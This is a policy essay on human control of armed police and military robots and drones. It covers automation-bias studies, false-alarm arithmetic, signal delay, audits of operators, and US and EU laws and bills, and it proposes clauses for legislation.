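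Experts may show less automation bias on tasks from their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies that showed no automation bias, all of experts doing familiar work. Three other studies of experts on familiar tasks found only weak evidence of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a counterexample, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones.

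That result matters for weapons because a good targeting system would also begin with a long run of correct suggestions. But a radiologist reading test images is not under time pressure and does not see a victim, and either difference could change the result.

Software can bias police specialists too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the list of possible matches from a fingerprint database. Examiners spent more time on whichever print the software seemed to have ranked first. They weren't deciding whether to use force, and tests of police operators who make that decision on a machine's advice are hard to find.

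Commanders also have to make moral judgements, such as how much civilian harm to accept. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot was about as persuasive as the human. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway, but the result suggests that advice can sway a judgement of proportionality in war as well as an identification.

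Warning operators that an AI can make errors is not enough to stop them from following its wrong advice. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. People without AI misclassified 4 per cent of those samples. People with AI misclassified 35 per cent, or 32 per cent if they had been warned that it could make errors. In a later phase, the warned group did better, misclassifying 15 per cent compared with 24 per cent for the unwarned group.

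The size of the bias varies so much between tasks that laboratory figures cannot replace a test of the actual operators using the actual weapon.

### Two hundred false alarms for ten guns

Suppose police put a gun detector at the entrance to a festival. Of 10,000 people scanned, 10 are armed. The detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else, so it produces about 210 alerts, of which about 10 are right. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it catches 99 per cent of guns, even though only about one in 21 alerts is right.

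The same detector can be nearly useless or nearly perfect depending on how many of the people in front of it are armed.

| Place | People scanned | Armed | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festival | 10,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 199.8 | 5% |
| School with one gunman | 1,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 20 | 5% |
| The gunman's corridor | 20 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.4 | 72% |
| Military position | 200 | 190 | 188 | 0.2 | 99.9% |

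An army could test the detector at a military position, find that almost every alert was correct, and then sell it to a school, where 20 of every 21 alerts would be wrong. An operator trained at the military position would also have learned to agree with the detector.

At ten seconds each, the festival's 210 alerts take 35 minutes to review. The operator can easily do this over six hours, but if the whole crowd arrives in the last half hour, the operator falls behind even without a break. In ten seconds the operator can enlarge the picture, see that a suspected gun is an umbrella, or send an officer over, but can't find out whether someone with a real pistol is an off-duty officer or whether they mean to use it.

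If the operator accepted false alerts as often as the cadets accepted wrong advice, about 8 per cent of the time, 17 unarmed people would be confirmed as armed. Even if the operator also confirmed every armed person, nearly two-thirds of those confirmed would be unarmed. At the public's rate of 18 per cent, the share would be almost four-fifths. Recognising guns may be easier or harder than recognising aircraft, but the operator would need to reject about 95 per cent of false alerts for even half of the people confirmed to be armed.

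If each confirmation released a bullet, police would shoot 17 unarmed people to stop 10 armed people who had not yet threatened anyone. With pepper gel, most of the 17 would recover, but they would have been sprayed because they were carrying umbrellas. Neither use of force is acceptable, because carrying a gun is not by itself a threat to life. At the festival, an alert should only lead an officer to take a closer look.

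In the school corridor, the evidence a pilot needs depends more on the kind of force. A pilot who hears shots and sees the flagged person holding a gun could reasonably use gel within seconds. Before using lethal force, the pilot should see that person shooting or about to shoot. If the pilot still hasn't seen what the rule requires after ten seconds, the weapon should stay locked.

### Old pictures and lost signals

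A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down. An operator on such a link sees a picture at least that old, and the command to fire takes another quarter of a second to return. Video processing and human reaction could plausibly bring the total to a second and a half. In that time a man running at five metres a second covers seven and a half metres, and an armed man can drop his gun. Local police links are usually faster, but a mobile network may slow down when many people near a shooting use their phones at once. A police force should measure the delay under those conditions and lock the weapon whenever the delay exceeds a set limit.

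The camera's angle matters as much as the delay. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking research, covers studies in which accurate shooting decisions depended on looking in the right place. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of their gaze on the object in his hand from 18 to 71 per cent. A drone directly overhead may show only the top of a suspect's head and his shoulders. From a good angle, though, a remote view can prevent a mistake. Isaacs and colleagues describe a case in Chula Vista, California, where a caller had reported a man waving a gun. A drone operator saw that the object was a lighter and told the officers on their way to him.

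When the link fails completely, a police weapon should lock and any electric current should stop. The machine should then stay, land or leave, whichever endangers the fewest people. A ground robot can usually stop where it is, but a drone above a crowd should not descend onto it. When the link returns, the operator should have to look again and approve again, because the threat may have ended. Armies may instead let some weapons that lose their link continue to a target that a person has already chosen.

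A partial failure is more dangerous than a complete one. If the video freezes while the trigger still works, the operator may fire at someone who surrendered five seconds ago. Engineers can prevent this by stamping the time on every frame and locking the weapon when the latest frame is too old.

### One pilot and several drones

Some scholars whom Isaacs and colleagues cite predict that one officer will supervise dozens of police robots. This could work for camera patrols, but when the robots are armed, it creates a queue for the officer's attention. Suppose each robot independently needs the officer's full attention a tenth of the time. When the officer is deciding whether to use force with one of four robots, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of the other three also needs attention. With ten robots, the chance is 61 per cent.

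The calculation assumes that the drones need attention independently, which is optimistic. In a shooting, a pilot may send all of them to the same building, where they will all need attention at once. One pilot can reasonably monitor several cameras, but before anyone uses a weapon, a colleague or an automatic hover should take over the other drones. If neither is available, the pilot should not have more than one armed drone in the air.

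### Whether distance makes operators more careful

Being out of danger may make a remote operator calmer, or it may make using force too easy. Isaacs and colleagues warn that a suspect seen on a screen may seem less like a person, and they quote a military drone pilot who compared his work to a video game. When several people watch the same feed, each may feel less responsible for the decision to use force, though one may also talk the others out of it.

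The best-known evidence that distance weakens restraint comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. When the victim was in another room, 65 per cent of participants gave what they were told was the strongest electric shock, compared with 30 per cent when they had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. But Milgram's participants were under orders, and some doubted that the shocks were real. A drone operator may also see a target's face on camera, while participants could not see a victim in another room.

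Police in Northern Ireland used less force after they received better protective clothing, which suggests the opposite, but those officers were still standing in front of the people they were policing. A 2013 study by Otto and Webber found that US Air Force drone pilots had about the same rate of mental-health diagnoses as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age. This suggests that drone pilots are not indifferent to their work, but people can be distressed by killing and still do it too readily.

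None of these studies compares remote and on-scene officers facing the same suspect. Until one does, policymakers shouldn't treat distance as a safeguard. A police force that arms its drones should record how long operators wait before using force and compare this with how long officers wait on similar calls they attend in person.

### An audit of human control

An auditor can't see into an operator's mind, but can check whether the operator had a real chance to refuse and sometimes took it.

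| What to check | What the auditor should find | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Information shown | Live video of the target's hands and surroundings, the age of the picture and the reason for the alert | A coloured box and a percentage |
| Time available | Enough time to look, and a weapon that stays locked when time runs out | Most approvals take two seconds, or silence counts as approval |
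| Power to refuse | An operator can refuse alone and without penalty | Refusing needs a supervisor's permission but approving does not |
| Refusal rate | A rate close to the software's known error rate | No refusals, although one recommendation in 20 is wrong |
| Logs | The video, recommendation, decision and exact times, in a file the operator cannot edit | A list of times marked "approved" |
| Drills with planted errors | Operators catch mistakes they did not expect, on the equipment they use at work | Everyone knows the date of the drill, or nobody counts the misses |
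| Named responsible person | One official who can ground the weapon and must answer for its use | The operator blames the software and the commander blames the operator |

The refusal rate is the easiest of these to misread. An operator who refused half the alerts at the festival would look independent but would still approve alerts for at least 95 unarmed people. A low refusal rate can also be right if the software is very accurate. The auditor therefore needs an estimate of the software's error rate where operators use it.

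Planted errors are a better test because the auditor knows the right answer. They should come after a long run of good recommendations, as they did for the radiologists. The drill should also include correct recommendations, or an operator could pass by refusing everything. Small drills prove little, because an operator who catches all 20 planted errors could still plausibly miss one in seven in the long run. An operator would have to catch about 100 without a miss to bring that plausible miss rate down to 3 per cent. The weapon must be disconnected throughout the drill.

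Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice. This offers little protection, because their participants gave an answer first and still reversed it most times the machine disagreed. It mainly helps auditors, who can see from the log how often an operator abandoned a correct judgement.

To check that a person can refuse an attack, an auditor has to examine the machine as well as the procedure. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone to attack autonomously. The manufacturer replied that an operator performs the drone's missions, but Bode found that the company had previously advertised both autonomous and manual modes. An auditor should look for any mode that lets the weapon attack without a person's approval and find out who can switch it on.

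Large police forces will produce more recordings than anyone can watch. Software may help to find suspicious approvals. Watts, del Pozo and colleagues (2025) studied two Arizona departments that were already trying AI review of body-camera footage (*Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera*). But the auditor should also watch a random sample, or the audit will depend on software that nobody has checked.

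### Who checks armies and police

Armies check weapons mainly before use, and they mostly do the checking themselves. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law, but it does not require them to publish their findings. When a strike goes wrong, another officer usually investigates.

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike until journalists at The New York Times reconstructed the man's day. An Air Force general then investigated and found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law, and nobody was disciplined. An audit of human control should catch these kinds of errors, but the general identified them only after journalists had shown that the strike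 needed investigating.

Police face more outside scrutiny than militaries do. Bystanders can often film them with phones, victims can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges, but none of this guarantees accountability. In the United States, qualified immunity protects officers from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law, and there are hardly any precedents on armed robots. Many civilian boards can only recommend discipline, and they depend on the department for records. In New Orleans, those records often lacked the details of drone flights.

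A body camera worn by a remote pilot would mostly film a desk, so the department should record the pilot's screen, voice and control inputs instead. Recording may still not change behaviour. A trial in Washington, D.C., randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 officers and found no detectable effect on their use of force.

Weaker scrutiny after the event is a good reason for stricter rules beforehand, because the rules have to prevent wrongful strikes that a court is unlikely to hear about. By that reasoning, armies need stricter advance rules than police in some respects, although the law gives them more freedom to use force in battle.

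An army that checks its own compliance, however, can ignore a strict rule as easily as a lenient one. Requiring three approvals instead of one may just add signatures without making anyone review the decision more carefully. Stricter rules should cover things that outsiders can verify without watching the battle, such as the weapon's sensors, a lock that prevents firing without approval, and logs held by an inspector outside the chain of command. They should not require a sailor to approve each shot at an incoming missile, because the sailor has too little time to do so, however poor the scrutiny is.

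Police should not get a looser rule in exchange for better scrutiny, since a lawsuit cannot bring back someone a robot killed by mistake. Private operators need the most attention. A company flying drones in a school may have neither a military weapons review nor a police oversight board, so a public auditor should test its pilots and have access to its logs before the first armed flight.

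## Writing the rule into law and testing it on cases

Inspectors can enforce only the rules that legislators or commanders have written down, and American legislators have written very little about human control. Their laws and bills on armed robots mostly cover whether a machine may carry a weapon, not who must approve its use. The criteria for allowing a machine to carry one vary between these laws and bills.

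| Law or bill | Who must obey it | What it bars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, 2015 | Police | Lethal weapons on drones | In force |
| Federal aviation law, 2018 | Anyone flying a drone outdoors | "Dangerous" weapons, unless regulators agree | In force |
| Illinois, 2023 | Police | All weapons on drones | In force |
| California AB 2681 | Civilians and police | Weapons on robots and drones | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
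| New York S3133 | Civilians | Weapons on robots and drones | A proposal in March 2025 |
| Illinois HB 5275 | Private operators | All weapons on drones | A proposal in February 2026 |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Everyone but the military, with narrow exceptions for police | All weapons against people, on robots and drones | Through the House, in a Senate committee in July 2026 |

### Laws that depend on harm

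North Dakota's law forbids police to authorise a drone that carries "lethal weapons". Its sponsor, state representative Rick Becker, wanted to ban all weapons on drones, but his colleagues narrowed the ban after a police association objected. Police there could therefore put a TASER or pepper spray on a drone without breaking this law, and the ban does not require a person to fire it. The meaning of "lethal" is also open to dispute. If an impact round fired from a drone killed someone, police and the bereaved family could reasonably disagree about whether the drone was legal.

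The federal rule has a similar threshold. A 2018 act forbids anyone to fly a drone carrying a "dangerous weapon" without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, and sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. The act uses the definition in a criminal statute, under which a dangerous weapon is anything used for, or "readily capable of", causing death or serious injury. A rifle qualifies, but pepper gel may not, and lawyers could dispute whether a TASER does. The FAA generally regulates only outdoor flight, so the rule does little about a drone that stays inside a school.

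The De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act would make the federal rule easier to satisfy by requiring the FAA to create a streamlined approval process for SWAT teams, according to the Office of Senator Jim Justice. The bill covers only American-made drones with non-lethal weapons, such as a TASER. A Texas Republican and a North Carolina Democrat have introduced a companion bill in the House. Justice says the drones would protect officers "without ever needing to use deadly force", but no one can promise that, because a TASER sometimes kills. His summary describes limits on the weapon, the team and the kind of emergency, but no requirement that a person decide on each shot.

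San Francisco's policy, which bars its police only from killing with robots, has the same gap as North Dakota's law.

### Laws that depend on the user

New York's Responsible Robotics Act, Senate Bill S3133, would ban civilians from selling, transferring, modifying or equipping robots and drones with mounted weapons, according to *New York law to ban civilians from weaponizing robots* (2025). Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* contrasts it with a Montana bill that would also have applied to local police.

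There is some reason to exempt police, who have training, discipline and a legal duty to protect people that a private individual arming a robot dog does not. But the exemption only makes sense if some other law limits what police do with the machine. In most American states, that law is the general one on police use of force, which is used to judge a shot after it has been fired and doesn't specify who or what must make the decision to fire.

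The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whatever type of organisation is involved. Targeting software that a private company builds for an army is therefore outside the act. If the army later uses the same software against rioters, the act's preamble indicates that the exclusion no longer applies. Drawing the line by purpose is better than drawing it between soldiers and police, because it follows the same boundary as the rules on force. The act excludes these systems because the EU's treaties leave national security to its members and because armed-conflict rules already govern attacks.

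Even when the act covers a weapon, it does not guarantee much human control. It requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, and its list of high-risk police uses includes lie detectors and the profiling of suspects but not weapons.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Drone Safety and Interference Prevention Act* (HB 5275, 2026) would bar a private person or company from putting any firearm, chemical irritant, impact projectile or other "lethal or non-lethal weapon" on a drone. A company like Mithril could not fly its pepper-gel drones in the state. The bill excludes every unit of government, and the state's separate ban on armed police drones applies to law-enforcement agencies. Neither would seem to cover a public school district that bought and flew its own armed drones. Armed ground robots would also seem to fall outside both, whoever operated them, because the bill defines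 a drone as an aerial vehicle.

HB 5275 also handles harm well, by applying the same ban to every weapon but basing the punishment on what happens. Under Illinois's usual sentencing ranges, arming a drone would bring less than a year in jail. The sentence would be one to three years if the drone injured someone, two to five if the injury was serious, and four to fifteen if it killed someone. Harm is much easier to use in setting a penalty than in deciding which weapons need a human operator, because a court knows how badly someone was hurt, while legislators can only guess in advance.

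### Bans on every weapon

Under Illinois's police drone law, as amended in 2023, police may fly drones over parades and other public events but may not fit them with any weapon, lethal or less-lethal. The rule fits in one sentence, and an officer can check compliance by looking at the drone.

California nearly adopted a wider ban. Assemblywoman Akilah Weber's AB 2681 would have made it an infraction to manufacture, modify, sell, transfer or operate an armed robot, with no exception for police. Both chambers passed it unanimously, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024.

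Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) quotes Governor Newsom's reasons for the veto. He supported sensible restrictions but wanted police to keep the option of using force by robot. His example was an armed, barricaded suspect, whom police sometimes drive into the open with a remotely operated robot that uses less-lethal force. The magazine remarks that this repeats the police lobby's argument almost word for word. The argument has some merit, because if a robot carries gas into a house where an armed man is alone, no officer has to stand at the door and nobody else breathes the gas.

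But the example covers only one use, and Newsom vetoed the entire bill to protect that use, which also blocked the ban on civilians arming robots. An exception for remotely operated, less-lethal force against an armed person with no bystanders nearby would have met his stated objection. It would also have made the law more complicated, and supporters of a complete ban worry that such an exception would come to cover more uses.

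Drafters must also decide which harms to prohibit and which machines to cover, as two New York City bills show. A 2021 bill, which Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended as a model, would have stopped city police from using armed robots and from using any robot in a way "substantially likely" to kill or seriously injure. The second ban matters because an unarmed robot can still hurt someone, as a drone does when it rams a person. A 2026 bill from Councilmember Jennifer Gutierrez lowers the threshold to any physical injury, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*, but does not apply to drones. It would stop police from fitting pepper spray to their robot dog, which few protesters will ever encounter, but not to drones flying over a protest.

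The EFF wants to ban armed police drones and ground robots. It also wants cities to avoid buying such machines and to stop multi-purpose ones from causing harm. Guariglia (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November, just after the Geneva conference, writing in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many lawmakers and residents are realising that no laws protect them from armed police robots. This is true of most of the country, though Illinois, North Dakota and a few other states are exceptions.

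### The Massachusetts bill, clause by clause

Massachusetts has the most developed state bill. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reports that the House passed it by 155 votes to 1. Michael Day, who presented it, cited the 2024 arrest of a Tennessee man who was preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, testified for the Senate's companion bill. In 2022 it and several other manufacturers had pledged not to weaponise their robots.

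The law firm Mintz (2026) pointed out that the bill would probably have to pass before formal sessions ended on 31 July 2026. On 16 July the Massachusetts Legislature (2026) still listed it with the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, and published accounts report no vote there since.

The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) bans any robot or drone carrying a device designed to threaten, incapacitate, injure or kill a person. It exempts the US Department of Defense, the state's National Guard and defence contractors. Governors sometimes send Guard soldiers to riots, and because of the exemption the ban would not apply to those soldiers, even though law-enforcement rules do.

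The exception covers bomb disposal, the destruction of *property* during an imminent threat to life, and related training. Press and legal summaries leave out the limit to property and say that police could use armed robots for bomb disposal or against "imminent threats", which makes it sound as if the exception would allow another killing like the one in Dallas. Police could use a robot to blow open a door but not to kill the man behind it. However, he may be close enough to the door for the blast to hit him. When a police robot brought down a house in Dixmont, Maine, with a man inside, it was also destroying property, and officers there could say he had just fired at them. The exception should require police to establish first that nobody is within range of the blast.

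The training exception seems to cite the wrong clauses. It allows training for "the uses permitted by clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training exception itself, and bomb disposal is in clause (i). Read literally, the text would let police use these robots to dispose of bombs but not practise doing so. The Senate could fix this by changing two numerals.

The penalties do not vary with harm. Anyone who knowingly possesses an armed robot would serve at least 18 months, whether it carried a machine gun or pepper spray. An earlier version of the bill, which the ACLU of Massachusetts supported, instead set fines of $5,000 to $25,000. The Illinois scale seems fairer to a teenager who foolishly arms a robot.

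Other parts are worth copying. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue and recover legal fees. Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot anywhere an officer would need a warrant to enter. Every quarter, they would also have to report the date, target, purpose and legal basis of each use, and the state would publish the reports each year.

### A pause instead of a ban

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, proposes in *Force* that legislators study police use of robots for force and meanwhile impose a moratorium. Police could not arm robots against people, use them in ways reasonably likely to injure or kill, or use them to threaten anyone. The moratorium would cover both lethal and less-lethal force, whether the robots are autonomous or remotely operated.

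The proposal gives two reasons for a pause. Police oversight in the United States is weak and the law shields officers from liability, so the risk is unreasonable at present. Researchers also know too little about how armed robots would affect people and their rights. Both reasons apply to less-lethal weapons as well as lethal ones. The first would weaken if legislators fixed the oversight, and the second if researchers studied those effects, so the proposal is for a pause rather than a permanent ban.

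The group also warns supporters of armed robots that, without rules, one badly planned use could cause a backlash that ends the use of robots for search and rescue too. Such a backlash seems realistic, since Axon lost most of its ethics board within days of announcing the TASER drone.

A task force could end the pause after surveying the available machines, setting criteria for their safety and accuracy, consulting the people most likely to face them, and proposing standards for their use. It would also consider removing immunity for reckless or negligent harm. While the pause lasts, nobody can measure how armed drones change police behaviour, and simulations have not predicted well what officers do with TASERs on the street. A small, public trial might eventually be the only way to find out. Opponents could object that equipment becomes permanent through trials, so a legislature that allows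 one should set its end date beforehand.

Whichever course a legislature chooses, the Policing Project's *Accountability* recommends that it list the authorised uses in detail rather than leave them to each department. New Orleans illustrates why, since a published manual there allowed armed drones for part of a summer.

### Grading by evidence and by autonomy

New York's 2026 counter-drone law, which concerns force against objects, grades measures by the strength of the evidence rather than by harm or user. It requires reasonable suspicion for non-kinetic measures, such as jamming a drone, and probable cause for kinetic ones, such as knocking it out of the air. American police know both standards well. Reasonable suspicion, which lets an officer stop someone briefly, requires specific facts rather than a hunch. Probable cause, which justifies an arrest, requires a fair probability of a crime.

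Courts refuse to put percentages on reasonable suspicion and probable cause. Suppose, for illustration, that they mean a 30 per cent and a 50 per cent chance that a drone is breaking the law. If police jammed drones at exactly the first threshold and shot them down at exactly the second, 70 of every 100 drones jammed and 50 of every 100 shot down would be harmless. That may be tolerable, because the state can pay a hobbyist for a broken drone. But if police used the 30 per cent threshold for electric shocks against people, they would shock 70 innocent people for every 30 guilty ones.

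Like the Pentagon's exemption for jammers, the scale does not account for where the drone falls. A drafter who adopts the New York thresholds should add a separate requirement to check what is below the drone.

A fellow at the US Army War College has proposed tightening human control as weapons become more autonomous. This makes sense if control includes testing, limits and senior approval before an attack, though it sounds contradictory if control means approving each shot. Under the broader definition, operators should have to do more before an attack when the weapon leaves them less to do during it.

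Sinclair starts from how lethal a weapon is and works out how much autonomy it may have, which is the reverse of the War College scale. The two scales can coexist, but they give different answers for a remotely operated bomb. It needs relatively little extra control on the War College scale, because a person steers it and sets it off, but the most on Sinclair's. Under a scale of autonomy, the police in Dallas would therefore have faced few extra requirements.

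### Five cases under four designs

To compare a uniform rule with the graded ones, suppose a legislature wrote each in its simplest form:

1. **Uniform:** a person approves every engagement.
2. **By harm:** a person approves every engagement with a lethal weapon. A less-lethal weapon may fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
3. **By user:** soldiers may let a weapon choose its targets within a set area and time. Police need an operator and a commander to approve each use.
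4. **By several factors:** an operator approves every use of force against a person, whoever the user is. Outside combat, a commander must also approve lethal force, and must be able to justify gas for everyone it will reach. A weapon may engage missiles, drones and military equipment by itself, within limits and under supervision.

Results in italics look wrong.

| Case | Uniform | By harm | By user | By several factors |
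|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence gun on a warship | *A sailor must approve each shot* | *A sailor must approve each shot* | The gun may fire by itself | The gun may fire by itself under supervision |
| Munition that hunts people in a set area | A soldier must approve each attack | A soldier must approve each attack | *The munition may choose whom to attack* | A soldier must approve each attack |
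| Police electroshock drone facing a gunman | The operator must approve each shock | *Software may fire while the operator watches* | *The operator must wait for a commander* | The operator must approve each shock |
| Police tear-gas drone over a protest | *The operator may drop the gas* | *Software may drop the gas while the operator watches* | *The operator may drop the gas if a commander agrees* | No gas, unless the commander can justify it for everyone below |
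| Soldiers with a less-lethal gun at a checkpoint | The operator must approve each shot | *Software may fire while the operator watches* | *Software may fire within a set area and time* | The operator must approve each shot |

The first two designs give the wrong result for the ship's gun because they require a person to approve each shot, and nobody has time to do that against a fast missile. The uniform rule makes no exception for speed. The harm-based rule requires approval because it is based on what a 20-millimetre gun would do to a person, even though the missile has no one aboard. A drafter could use the harm to the actual target instead, but the rule would then depend on the target as well as the weapon.

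A lower uniform standard would let the gun fire. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for every weapon. But such a standard would also permit the munition, unless it stopped being uniform and set different rules for targeting missiles and people.

The user-based rule permits the munition because an army operates it. Its commander has marked an area on a map and set a time limit, as the rule requires. But these limits do not protect a soldier who drops his weapon inside the area.

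The harm-based rule is too lenient for the electroshock drone because it lets the drone fire without an operator. This saves little time, and the software might shock a plain-clothes officer who has drawn his pistol. The user-based rule is too strict because police must wait for a commander, a much longer delay, while a man is shooting people. The legislature can't fix this by lowering the standard for police, because the same standard governs their rifles and any level will be wrong for one of the two weapons.

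Three of the four designs allow the tear gas. Under the uniform rule, the operator has done everything the law requires. But if five people in a group of 100 are throwing bottles, he has made one careful decision and gassed 95 people who gave him no reason to. Adding a commander to the decision doesn't reduce that number. A rule about who decides doesn't settle whether the weapon suits the situation, and complying with it can hide the fact that the weapon is unsuitable.

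Both rules let the software fire at the checkpoint, the harm-based rule because the rounds are only sponge-tipped and the user-based rule because soldiers switched it on. Neither fact helps the woman who has walked forward because she did not understand an order. If police took over the same gun the next morning, the user-based rule would require two approvals for each shot, although the crowd and the law on force had not changed.

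The fourth design has no italics, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone can add a factor for each awkward case until no italics remain. New cases are a better test, and some are uncomfortable.

A civilian lorry speeding towards the gate of a base is an object, but it is not military equipment and it has a driver, so an operator must approve the shot. At 20 metres a second, a lorry 100 metres away arrives in five seconds, which is barely enough time to decide whether the driver is a bomber or the brakes have failed. The base can give the operator 15 seconds by moving its outer barrier to 300 metres, but a patrol that stops on a road for ten minutes cannot do this.

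The simple version of the design would let a police jammer automatically bring down drones over a football crowd, which is plainly the wrong result. Drones are on its list of permitted targets, and it has no condition to protect the people underneath. The legislature would have to add one, and then presumably another. A long rule is also harder to remember and easier to argue around than "a person approves every shot". At a minimum, officials should work through the factors before the weapon is deployed and lock the answer into its settings, since nobody will have time to consult a list of conditions when a gunman is on the screen.

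### Clauses for any such rule

Some clauses are necessary whichever design a legislature picks. The bills in Massachusetts, Illinois and New York supply parts of most of them.

1. **Definitions.** The rule should cover weapons on any machine that works at a distance from its operator, whether it flies, rolls or sits on a post. It should also cover any other use of such a machine that is likely to injure someone. The Massachusetts bill requires a device capable of movement or flight, which leaves room to argue about a gun fixed above a checkpoint, and it does not clearly cover a drone that rams people but carries nothing. The Illinois bill has a useful definition of an operator: someone who controls or causes the operation of a drone, including "through autonomous or programmed means". Nobody can then say that the program was flying it. Contractors, and soldiers doing police work, need to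 be in the definitions by name.

2. **Approval.** The text should name the rank or role of the person who approves each use of force, what that person must be able to see, and what they must conclude. If one approval can cover several engagements, the text should state how many, over what area and for how long. A further shock or spray against a person needs a new decision. No officer should be able to waive these requirements on the day, as a captain could have done under the New Orleans draft.

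3. **Loss of signal.** A police weapon should lock until the operator can look and approve again, and a military weapon should not start choosing its own targets because the enemy has jammed it. The maximum age of the picture should be a number in the regulations, so that an engineer can test for it.

4. **Reporting.** Police should report every use, every threat of use and every launch of an armed machine, including launches that ended without force. The Massachusetts list needs three additions: the operator, the person who approved the use, and any injuries. An outside body should hold a copy of the video and logs. Armies can't publish everything while fighting, but they can give the full record to a legislative committee at once and release a summary after a fixed period.

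5. **Review.** An elected body should approve the purchase and the written policy before a police force arms anything. Auditors should then test whether the human decision is real, using planted errors and the other checks on operators. A major software update should trigger new tests, since the weapon that comes out of an update may not be the one that passed. Permission should also expire after two or three years. Supporters then have to show that the weapon has done some good, which is fairer than making opponents prove, from the police force's own records, that it has done harm.

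6. **Remedy.** Victims need a right to sue and to recover their legal costs. The Massachusetts bill gives them one only for a violation of the law, so someone whom a robot shocks by mistake, while everybody follows the rules, might get nothing. Strict liability of the kind Sinclair proposes would close that gap, and taking part of the compensation from the police budget would give the department a reason to care. Soldiers' victims abroad can rarely sue at all. For them the rule should require an investigation by someone outside the unit, a published finding, and payment to the family without a court case.
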